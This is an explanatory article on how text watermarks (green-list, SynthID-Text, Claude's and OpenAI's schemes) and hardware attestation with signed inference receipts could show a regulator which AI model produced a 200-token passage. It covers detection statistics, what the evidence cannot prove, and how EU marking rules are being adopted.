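# Hardware Attestation and Text Watermarks as Proof That a Text Came from an AI Model

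## What do provenance, watermarking and hardware attestation mean?

The provenance of a text is where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. Two technologies can supply evidence that a text came from an AI language model. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which someone with the right secret key can detect. A hardware attestation is a statement about which software a machine was running, signed with a key held in a secure chip. Researchers invented text watermarks to recognise AI text, whereas attestation grew out of efforts to protect data on other people's computers.

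Suppose a passage of 200 tokens appears on a website without a byline, and a regulator wants to know whether a certain company's model wrote it. Tokens are the words or parts of words in which a language model writes, and 200 of them make about 150 words of English. The European Union's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content covers free-form text, meaning plain text with no file around it that could carry a label. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies that follow the code must watermark such text when it is longer than 200 tokens and need not when it is shorter, so this passage is exactly at the threshold.

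### What the regulator might be asking

"Where did this come from?" can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

The broadest question is whether any AI wrote the passage, and no single company's watermark can settle that. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company's key yields only a likelihood that Claude, its family of models, had a part in the text. A negative result could mean that a person wrote the text or that a rival's model did, since that model would use a different key or method. Detection software such as Pangram is designed to recognise AI writing in general, but it relies on phrases that models overuse and has no access to any key.

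A narrower question is whether a particular company's system wrote the passage. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own products, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises watermarks on all of these routes. A positive result would therefore point to Claude but would not show whose product the writer had used.

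A regulator may also need to know which exact model weights produced the text. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and each version of a model has its own. Anthropic lists nineteen Claude models with watermark support, and describes a positive result as a sign of Claude in general. The version can matter in law because AI systems already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months to start marking their output. An unmarked passage from that autumn could therefore be lawful if it came from an old system and a breach if it came from a new one.

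Somebody may also have rewritten half the passage after it left the model and before it appeared on the website. Or a person may have written all of it in Polish and asked the model for an English version. Anthropic says that a translation carries the watermark because the model chose every word, even though the ideas are someone else's.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that OpenAI's GPT has about 100,000 possible tokens, including punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The company's server then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

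Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "The weather today was cold and". In its invented odds, "overcast" has a 55 percent chance, "grey" has a smaller one, and "sugary" is rare. The server draws each token at random according to such odds, so the same request produces different wording each time. A setting called temperature changes how much chance enters the draw, and at zero the server takes the most likely token. Some openings leave almost no choice. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do.

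### Hashes, signatures and secure chips

Attestation needs a few tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size, including hundreds of gigabytes of model weights, into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a very different hash, so two people can check that they hold the same model by comparing their hashes.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a code, the signature, from a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed that exact document. If a newspaper signed its articles this way, the check would fail on a copy with one comma moved. The check cannot show who used the private key, so a signature made with a stolen key also passes.

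A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner and other software from reading or altering what runs in it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that a TEE disables debugging tools, which would otherwise let an operator watch or change the program as it runs.

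An outsider can't easily tell whether a program really is running in a TEE. Mike Bursell, who directs an industry body for this technology, illustrates the problem in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. In his example, he asks a man called Phil to run a program in a TEE because he doesn't trust Phil to leave it alone. Phil says he has done so, but Bursell can't rely on this assurance because it comes from the person he distrusts.

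The solution is to get the answer from the chip. As software loads into the TEE, the processor hashes it to produce the measurement. The chip then signs an attestation report containing the measurement, using a private attestation key that should never leave the hardware. The chip's manufacturer issues a certificate for that key, which lets a stranger distinguish a genuine chip from a program imitating one. According to Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained*, the signature covers the initial contents of the TEE, a fresh number from whoever requests the report, and a message from the software inside. The fresh number stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.

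A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. As Costan and Devadas note, the machine's owner can load any program, and the chip will still sign its hash. The protection comes from the person checking, who compares the hash with an expected value and refuses to proceed if they differ. Someone therefore has to supply the regulator with a trustworthy list of which hash belongs to which model.

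### A pattern in the text and a record beside it

To watermark text, the server replaces the ordinary random number in the draw with one computed from a secret watermark key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check how well the words fit the pattern. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but anyone with a list of the moves could later work out that pi had probably produced them. The evidence builds up with length, since one fitting word means nothing by itself. Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal with OpenAI's prototype, so the regulator's passage is near the lower end of that range.

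A hardware attestation report can establish that a genuine chip loaded software with a given hash. It does not cover the wording of any answer, so by itself it has no connection to the 200 tokens on the website. To connect them, a provider would have to issue an inference receipt, a signed record that ties one request and one answer to a model hash and an attestation report. The regulator could then compare the passage with the recorded answer.

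A watermark is part of the text, while an attestation is a separate record. If someone copies a passage from a chat window to a website, the watermark goes with it, but the attestation report stays in the log or database where it was stored. A regulator looking at the website has no attestation to verify until someone produces that report, and the people able to produce it may prefer not to. However, a signed copy of the answer can show that the text is exactly as it was signed, which a watermark cannot do because it survives light editing.

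Content Credentials, an open standard also known as C2PA, are another way to record origin. They attach a signed note to a file's metadata, and Anthropic adds one to the images Claude produces. A pasted paragraph has no file metadata, so it can't carry the note. Aaronson also considered having the provider store every output and look up suspicious text later. He thought this possible, and perhaps necessary in high-stakes cases such as law enforcement, but worried that lookups would expose how other people use the model. He also noted that a match wouldn't always prove origin, because a model that once listed the first hundred prime numbers is not the source of every such list. A regulator would have to trust the provider about each entry in the database, though a chip's signature could help with this.

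Bursell warns that the word "attestation" is also used more loosely. RAND applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which differ from a chip's signature over a hash.

### Who is involved, and what they want

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It wants to comply cheaply, keep its weights and its customers' conversations secret, and avoid blame for text its model did not write. The deployer uses the system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a media outlet whose editors publish AI-generated text about current events. The website's publisher is a deployer if its own editors had the model write the passage, but a platform that only hosts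 a stranger's post is not.

The machine's owner is often a cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe its interest as hosting the model while assuring everyone else that it cannot access their weights or data. The chip maker, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, certifies the attestation keys, so every conclusion drawn from an attestation report depends on the chip maker's competence and honesty. This role also gives the chip maker commercial power. Costan and Devadas objected that the original version of Intel's technology forced computer owners to get approval, in practice from Intel, for each protected program they wanted to run.

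The reader usually has only the text. The regulator wants evidence that holds up even if the provider denies everything, which is difficult with a watermark because the provider holds the key. Anthropic has opened its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some others in a private preview, but they still rely on Anthropic's tool for the result.

In Costan and Devadas's account of attestation, the user trusts the chip's manufacturer and distrusts the computer's owner. The AI provider and the computer's owner may be the same company. Google, for example, develops Gemini and runs a cloud that serves AI models. When a regulator investigates such a company, the TEE has to resist tampering by a party that wrote the software, keeps the machine in its own building and may gain from a false record. The chip maker is then the only outside party in the chain. Google also designs AI chips,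 so there may be no outside party at all.

### From SGX to the EU marking duty

Attestation is the older of the two technologies. Earlier security hardware could attest to all the software on a computer, which left a checker with a lot to verify. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) reduced this to one protected program and its data. Quarkslab's *Overview of Intel SGX* dates its introduction to 2015, with the sixth generation of Core processors, and AnandTech's *Software Guard Extensions on Specific Skylake CPUs Only* reports that it was part of Intel's plans by 2013.

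Aaronson proposed his watermark publicly in November 2022, halfway through a year at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built the prototype. He had plagiarism and mass-produced propaganda in mind, and conceded that paraphrasing the text with another AI would defeat the scheme. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which appeared in January 2023, describes a method that makes a model more likely to choose tokens from a "green list". Its experiments used passages of about 200 tokens, the same length as the one on the website. They showed that favouring green-list tokens more strongly makes the pattern easier to find but may distort the writing. In one favourable setting, 35 tokens were enough for an average score more than five standard deviations above that expected for unmarked text.

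SGX protects programs on ordinary processors, but large language models run on graphics chips (GPUs). NVIDIA uses the term "confidential computing" for work inside TEEs. It released a preview of this feature on the H100 in July 2023 and calls that chip the first GPU to support it. The H100 must be paired with a processor that has its own TEE. Microsoft made such machines generally available to rent in September 2024, and Krishnaprasad Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, recommended them for small to medium-sized models.

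In 2024, Google DeepMind published its SynthID-Text watermarking method in *Nature*, and Google began watermarking Gemini's text. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had dropped its own watermarking plans by that September, after a company survey in which almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if its text were watermarked.

Two years after that decision, EU law began to require that AI output be marked in machine-readable form. The EU published the code of practice on 10 June 2026, and OpenAI signed its section for providers, as did Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic. The AI Act's marking duty took effect on 2 August, but the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for systems already on the market. Anthropic chose a version of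 SynthID-Text for Claude and applies it worldwide because it has not found a durable way to limit the watermark to Europe.

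## How is a watermark put into text and found again?

The green-list method and SynthID-Text both add the watermark when the server draws the next token. The green-list method changes the odds, while SynthID-Text, like Aaronson's earlier proposal, keeps the model's odds and changes only the source of the random numbers.

### The green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland begin *A Watermark for Large Language Models* with a deliberately crude watermark. For each new token, the server hashes the previous token and uses the hash to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list of equal size. The server then draws the new token only from the green list.

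A given token always has the same hash, so it always produces the same two lists. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists from the finished text, without running the model or seeing the prompt. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use red tokens about half the time. The chance that such a writer uses no red tokens in a run of 16 tokens is 1 in 65,536.

The crude version produces bad text when only one token fits. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model can never write "Barack Obama". Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore softened the rule. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and then converts these scores into probabilities. The soft version adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token before the conversion and still allows red tokens.

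With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If two words were equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. But a red token with a probability of 99.9 percent keeps at least 99.3 percent. The pattern therefore builds up where the model had real alternatives, while a near-certain word like "Obama" is almost always still chosen. To stop outsiders from rebuilding the lists, a provider can mix a secret watermark key into the hash. The lists can also depend on several preceding tokens instead of one.

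### Counting green tokens

The test starts by assuming that the writer had no knowledge of the lists. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, G the number of green ones and g the green share of the vocabulary. Under the assumption, G should be close to gT, with a standard deviation of √(Tg(1 − g)). The test score says how many standard deviations G lies above that expectation:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

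Suppose the detector counts 128 green tokens in the regulator's 200-token passage, with lists of equal size. Unmarked text would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so the score is z = 28 / 7.07 = 3.96. If the scores of unmarked texts follow the normal bell curve, the chance that an unmarked text scores at least this high is about 0.00004, or 1 in 27,000. This is not the chance that this particular passage is unmarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put their threshold at z = 4, which the passage misses by one green token.

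Marked text usually crosses the threshold by a wide margin. The team had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue about 500 news-like web texts for roughly 200 tokens each. With δ = 2 and lists of equal size, the continuations had 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4 percent of them crossed the threshold. Halving δ to 1 cut the share to 76.7 percent, and raising it to 5 brought it to 99.6 percent. None of the human-written texts in these runs crossed the threshold, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm an error rate of 3 in 100,000.

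The real error rate is probably somewhat higher, because the bell curve only approximates the distribution of green token counts. If each token independently has an even chance of being green, the exact chance of 128 or more green tokens in 200 is about 0.000046, while the curve gives 0.000037. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z-score test produces more false positives than its formula predicts.

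Real text also doesn't behave exactly like coin tosses. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) pooled 4,000 unmarked passages from a language model and found that their z-scores did not follow the standard bell curve under either of two ways of drawing up the lists. The cumulative curves differed by at most about 5 to 7 percentage points, but that could still hide a large relative error at the far end, where a chance of 0.00004 lies.

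Repetition is one cause of false positives that a detector can correct for. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" and a human author uses the name ten times, the test counts ten independent successes when there was only one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of tokens only once. A provider would still be wise to measure its false positive rate on a large body of unmarked text before quoting a probability.

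### Keeping the odds and changing the dice

Aaronson's scheme uses the key and the preceding few tokens to compute a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. In the simplest case, the model rates several tokens as equally likely, and the server picks the one with the highest number.

When tokens have unequal probabilities, the server raises each token's number r to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the largest result. Suppose the model gives "overcast" 60 percent and "grey" 40 percent. If the key assigns 0.8 to both, the results are 0.69 for "overcast" and 0.57 for "grey", so the server picks "overcast". If the key assigns 0.5 to "overcast" and 0.8 to "grey", the results are 0.31 and 0.57, so it picks "grey". Over many different contexts, the server picks "overcast" 60 percent of the time, as it would without a watermark.

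The detector recomputes the number for each token in the text. These numbers average one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because tokens with high numbers were more likely to be chosen. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that people found it counterintuitive that a scheme could leave a signal without altering the model's probabilities.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament. The server hashes the last four tokens together with the key and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances to the next round, with ties settled at random,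 and the final winner becomes the next token. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, and a highly probable token can fill several of those places.

One round shows why this preserves the odds. Suppose again that "overcast" has 60 percent and "grey" 40 percent, and the server draws two candidates. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 84 percent. With the scores reversed, it wins only if both candidates are "overcast", which happens 36 percent of the time. These two cases are equally likely, and their chances average 60 percent. If both words have the same score, the chance is also 60 percent. With the green-list method at δ = 2, the chances are 92 and 17 percent, which average 54 percent, so that method shifts the model towards its less likely words.

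Researchers call a watermark "non-distortionary" if it preserves the model's odds in this averaged sense. The term has caused some confusion, and Dathathri and colleagues distinguish weaker and stronger versions of it. The weakest requires only that each token, averaged over the random seeds, has the probability that the model gave it. Stronger versions require the same for a whole response, or for several responses taken together. A tournament with two competitors in every match meets the weakest definition.

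The same four tokens may occur twice in a response, and the watermark would then favour the same continuation both times. In some schemes this has made the text repeat itself in loops. SynthID-Text therefore switches the watermark off whenever a four-token context has already occurred in the response. The configuration the team tested checks for repeats only within each response, so answers to the same question resemble each other somewhat more than they would without a watermark.

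The detector averages the scores over all tokens and all rounds. The team generally used 30 rounds, so a 200-token passage yields 6,000 zeros and ones. An unmarked passage should have about 3,000 ones, with a standard deviation of about 39 if the scores are independent, so 3,155 ones would be four standard deviations too many. Each further round adds less to the signal, because every round uses up some of the model's freedom to choose the word. A provider that wants a stronger signal can put more than two competitors in each match, but this distorts the odds and lowers the text's quality somewhat.

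Claude's watermark is one of those that preserve the model's word probabilities. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes it as a green-list method, which conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, Anthropic has not disclosed which SynthID-Text settings it uses.

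### The live test on Gemini

The SynthID-Text study of 2024 included the first large test of a text watermark on a commercial chatbot. Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Dathathri and colleagues compared how often users clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

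This is good evidence that the watermark did not make the average conversation worse, but weaker evidence about unusual requests. An average over all of Gemini's traffic could hide damage to a rare kind of task, and the rates reflect only the responses users chose to rate. In a second, smaller but better controlled experiment, raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open Google model, to 3,000 questions that called for plain explanations. They found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no loss either.

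The team measured detection separately, on Gemma and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the results do not give a detection rate for Gemini. It scored human-written answers, set the threshold so that 1 percent of them would be wrongly flagged as watermarked, and counted how many watermarked answers scored above it. SynthID-Text detected more of them than Aaronson's method at equal text length, and its lead was larger at low temperatures, where the model has less freedom in choosing words. It also detected far more watermarked text than the green-list method for the same loss of quality.

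A false positive rate of 1 percent is common in this research, but it is about 300 times the nominal rate of the green-list test at z = 4, so detection rates measured at these two thresholds can't be compared directly. The team also tested a detector that gives no answer when a score falls in the uncertain middle range. It could catch 95 percent of marked texts, with 1 percent false positives among the texts it did judge.

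### Why length and word choice matter

If the share of green tokens stays constant, the z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. The table uses the 64 percent green share from the worked example and varies only the length.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance for unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 1.98 | 1 in 42 |
| 100 | 64 | 2.80 | 1 in 390 |
| 200 | 128 | 3.96 | 1 in 27,000 |
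| 400 | 256 | 5.60 | 1 in 93 million |

A page of prose with this pattern would be hard to explain as chance, but a short social media post would prove very little. In practice, the share of green tokens varies with how many good choices the model had at each step, which researchers measure as entropy. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and high if many tokens are about equally likely.

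Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out the connection for their method using a variant of entropy they call spike entropy. For token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of p/(1 + cp) over all tokens, where c depends on δ and the green share. With δ = 2 and green and red lists of equal size, c is about 0.76, and spike entropy ranges from 0.57, when the next token is certain, to almost 1, when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary. They prove that, with these settings, the expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the text's length in tokens times the average spike entropy.

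For 200 tokens, this bound is 100 green tokens if only one token was possible at each step, the same as for unmarked text, and 176 if all tokens were equally likely. The news-like passages in the experiment had an average spike entropy of 0.807, which gives a lower bound of 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5.

Aaronson proved a similar result for his scheme, a limit on how many tokens a detector needs for a given level of confidence. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the average entropy, so text with half the entropy needs to be about four times as long.

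This problem is worst in factual passages. Two of the failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues print are sports reports. In one, the model continued a hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, and its text scored only 2.40. In the other, the model reproduced an interview with a footballer almost word for word, apparently from memory, and the text scored −1.13, slightly below the average for unmarked text. Google DeepMind (2024) says that SynthID works best on long and varied responses, such as an essay or a theatre script.

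Computer code often leaves little choice too, since a wrong symbol can break the program. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, but that the watermark can still appear in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

When a model proofreads, it outputs the whole text again, but because it is told to change only the errors, the original text determines nearly every token. Suppose the model corrects ten tokens in a 200-token letter. Even if all ten are green, and half of the rest are green by chance, the letter has 105 green tokens and a green-list score of 0.71. About one in four unmarked letters would score at least as high. A regulator who tests a lightly proofread letter should therefore expect a negative result, even though an AI worked on it.

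Newer models may be harder to watermark than the ones in these early experiments. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still. OPT-1.3B is tiny by 2026 standards, so its 98.4 percent detection rate is a poor guide to the rate for a current assistant on the same test.

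### Which companies mark their text

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a text watermark. By early December, its list of supported models ran from the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, back to Claude Opus 3. Six of the older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably watermark their output if the temperature, top_k or top_p differs from the default. Top_k limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability.

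Anthropic doesn't explain the exception. The published method doesn't require it, since Dathathri and colleagues say that SynthID-Text works at any temperature above zero and with any top_k of at least two. The exception may come from how Anthropic added the watermark to models it had already released.

Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app since 2024, but it was unclear whether it also watermarked text that developers get through its programming interface (API). The developer of a small European game asked on Google's forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. A respondent first said that the API's text carried no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. After checking with colleagues, the same respondent said that text from both the API and Google AI Studio was watermarked.

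Other developers asked for a written statement they could show a regulator. They learned that Google doesn't publish when each model began marking, and that forum replies are not legal advice. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) praises SynthID but doesn't say whether it covers text from the API. The corrected forum answer is probably right, but it is weak evidence for a compliance file.

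OpenAI was late to watermark text. Besides the risk of losing customers, it had worried about tampering and about stigma for people who write English as a second language, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of AI companies. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) listed ways to mark images but none for text. In September, OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* still mentioned watermarks only for images and audio.

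On 5 October, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would phase in text watermarking, which it describes as an early technology with significant limitations. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, calls the system textGrain. It marks eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI therefore leaves most of its text outside Europe unmarked.

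OpenAI's own tests show that a commercial watermark can fall well short of the results in early experiments. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages when the false positive target is 1 percent. It therefore misses about one in five unedited passages at the length where the EU code's duty begins.

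Meta and Mistral signed the same code, but neither appears to have publicly described a text watermark for its own services. InfoQ mentions only image marking for Meta. Both companies also release model weights for anyone to download, and whoever runs a downloaded model controls how its tokens are drawn, so they can leave the watermark out.

### Who can run a detector

A watermark is useful to a regulator only if someone will test the passage. Anthropic's detector was still in private preview in early December 2026. It is also open to selected businesses that must check the marks on their own Claude output, and others can register their interest. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) pointed out in November that most people cannot test a text for Claude's mark. OpenAI is opening its detector to researchers first.

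Google seems to have narrowed access to its watermark detection for text. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that approved journalists and researchers could test text with Google's online tool. Around the same time, Aaronson complained that Google was stingy with access, so the tool was of limited use to colleagues who wanted to check their students' essays. By late 2026, according to the forum thread, the tool handled only images, video and audio. Google has released an open-source SynthID detector for text, but it works only for people who run their own model with their own key. A version for Google Cloud customers is in development but has no release date.

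*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence on the provider a trust bottleneck. It points to research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a provider prove it had run the detector correctly on a text without revealing the key.

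## How does a chip's signature tie an answer to particular model weights?

Checking an attestation requires no secret key, so a regulator does not have to rely on the provider's own detector, as it does with a watermark. If the provider suspected of generating the 200-token passage hands over its record of the answer, the regulator can follow a chain of signatures and hashes from the chip maker to the words on the website, although it has to trust someone at every link.

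### From the chip maker to the answer

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) place a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, in a TEE. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the virtual machine obtains an attestation report. The processor lists what it has measured and adds a code that only this processor can compute. A small Intel program, running in a separate TEE on the same computer, checks the code and signs the list with the attestation key. The list passes through software that the computer's owner controls, but if the owner altered the list, the code or the signature would no longer match.

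The regulator checks this signature, then the certificate for the attestation key, and so on up to the root certificate that Intel publishes. If every check passes, a genuine Intel chip signed the report, provided Intel has kept its keys secret and certified only real chips. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, a developer's audit of an AI service, considers whether a chip maker might help an AI company sign false reports. Bednar thinks Intel would not risk its reputation for the small companies he has in mind. This argument is weaker for an AI provider that is one of the chip maker's largest customers.

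Users who leave these checks to a verification service have to trust that service too. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* objects that Microsoft's service is a proprietary black box, so its users get Microsoft's signature instead of a hardware claim they can verify themselves. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an attested AI product, Intel runs a similar service and offers proof that the service ran unmodified code inside SGX.

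The attestation report identifies the software only by its hash, so the regulator also has to find out what the program with that hash does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties read the source code and compile it with a reproducible process, which gives everyone the same program and therefore the same hash. Without a reproducible process, whoever compiles the program could add functions that aren't in the published code. Here the regulator relies on whoever reviewed the source code, which could be its own staff.

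Even a correct measurement may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the program in the TEE as a loader, which receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The same loader can run many models, so its measurement is the same whichever one it loads. The loader therefore has to hash the weights as it reads them and report the result, which the regulator can trust only as far as it trusts the loader.

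To link the hash to a named model, the regulator needs a reference hash to compare it with. Anyone can download an open model and hash the files. With a closed model such as Claude, only the provider has the files, so the regulator would need the reference hash on record before a dispute arose. Providers could supply it without giving away their weights, since nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

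Finally, to sign answers, the software generates a pair of keys inside the TEE when it starts. It puts the public key, or a hash of it, into a part of the attestation report that software may fill in, so the chip's signature covers the key. The private key stays in the TEE and, as Bednar notes, disappears when the machine restarts. Until then, the software can sign every answer with it, and anyone with the attestation report can tell that the signature came from the measured software, as long as the software does not leak the private key.

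### The Attested Inference Receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) sets out a format for such signed answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists it as work in progress, and the version of 5 July 2026 expires on 6 January 2027. Competing proposals include *AI Attestation Receipts*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026. AIR is a useful example because it is unusually explicit about what a receipt cannot prove.

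A typical receipt is smaller than a kilobyte because it holds hashes of the prompt and answer rather than the texts themselves. Sixteen fields are required and two are optional. The table lists the fields that matter most to a regulator.

| Field | Content | How a regulator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the weights file or files | Compare it with a known hash for the model |
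| Request hash | Hash of the prompt | Hash the prompt, if somebody supplies it |
| Response hash | Hash of the answer | Hash the original answer |
| Attestation hash | Hash of the attestation report | Obtain the report, hash it and verify its signatures |
| Measurements | Hashes of the software in the TEE | Compare them with the attestation report |
| Nonce (optional) | A random number from whoever wants to check that the receipt is fresh | Only the party that supplied the number can check it |
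| Model name, version and time | Entries made by the software | No independent check |

Hashing the texts keeps them private in most cases, but not when only a few texts are possible. If the answer was "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A provider can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the hash, but the regulator would then need that value as well.

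### Checking the passage

Suppose the provider gives the regulator the receipt, the attestation report, the prompt and the original answer. The regulator's software confirms that the receipt has the right format and that its signature matches the public key before reading the receipt's contents.

The regulator then hashes the answer and compares the result with the response hash. This requires the complete answer, exactly as the provider's software hashed it. If the passage on the website was one paragraph of a longer answer, its hash would not match, and the regulator would have to verify the whole answer and find the passage in it.

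The next step is to compare the model hash with those on the regulator's list. A match would point to an exact version of the model, whereas Anthropic's watermark only points to Claude in general.

So far, the regulator has a statement signed by the holder of a certain key. Tsyrulnikov calls this result "AIR-local" and forbids anyone to present it as proof that a TEE was involved. To establish that a TEE was involved, the regulator hashes the attestation report, compares the result with the attestation hash and verifies the report's signatures up to the chip maker's root certificate. It must also check that the report contains the receipt's public key. Otherwise, someone could pair a genuine attestation report with receipts from unrelated software to make them look credible.

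The regulator also compares the measurements in the receipt with those in the report and decides whether it accepts the software they identify. On Intel TDX, the required measurements cover only the underlying platform. The format makes the measurements that identify the AI software optional, so the regulator has to insist on them. It must reject a TEE in debug mode and normally also a chip whose security software is out of date or revoked.

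If everything matches, a program that the regulator knows, running in a genuine TEE, has recorded that this answer came from this prompt and these weights.

### What the receipt leaves open

Tsyrulnikov points out that the model hash alone does not prove that the hashed weights ran, or even that the program loaded them. To establish this, the regulator has to examine how the measured software loads its model. The hash also describes the stored files, while the provider may run the model in a compressed or otherwise optimised form that can behave slightly differently.

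The two text hashes have a similar weakness. They fix the wording of the prompt and the answer, but do not prove that the model produced that answer from that prompt. A program that was faulty or written to deceive could sign an answer that a person had written. Running the prompt again would not settle the matter, because the model draws its tokens at random and, as Tsyrulnikov notes, GPUs in commercial use generally don't reproduce a computation exactly. The format has no fields for the temperature or the random seed. A later version might add them, but the program would fill them in, so the regulator would still have to rely on the program's code.

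The attestation report and the receipt also don't prove when an answer was produced. The report usually dates from when the software started, which may be long before it produced the answer. The receipt has its own timestamp, but the software takes it from the machine's clock. On Amazon's Nitro system, for instance, the TEE has no independent clock and uses the host computer's. A provider therefore could not prove with a receipt alone that an unmarked text was older than the EU's marking duty.

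A nonce, a fresh random number, gives better evidence of timing, but only to the party that supplied it. A customer who sends one and finds it in the receipt knows that the software signed the receipt after receiving the number. A regulator who checks the receipt months later did not choose the number, so they cannot tell when it was sent.

Receipts may also be missing. The software numbers them, but the numbering starts over whenever the software restarts, and an unbroken series does not prove that the provider handed over every receipt. Tsyrulnikov suggests combining the format with a public log, which would independently record when each receipt was entered. But the log would not include receipts the provider never submitted, so the provider could still withhold the one for the passage.

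The software for the format is at the demonstration stage. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, tried it in February 2026 on Amazon's Nitro system and on two types of Google machine with Intel TDX. The software fully checks receipts against the attestation report only on Nitro. On the Google machines, the report named in the receipt dates from start-up, and a separate attestation covers the signing key. Under the draft's rules, those receipts count only as AIR-local. On Nitro, Amazon both owns the computers and certifies their attestation reports, so the regulator has no independent chip maker to rely on.

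### Why the CPU and the GPU need a joint attestation

An ordinary processor, or CPU, can't run a large language model at a useful speed. The software in the CPU's TEE therefore sends the weights and the prompt to a GPU, which does most of the computing and returns the results. If the GPU is unprotected, the machine's owner may be able to read the weights or change the results on the way back. The CPU's attestation would still pass every check, and the receipt for a tampered answer would still contain the right model hash.

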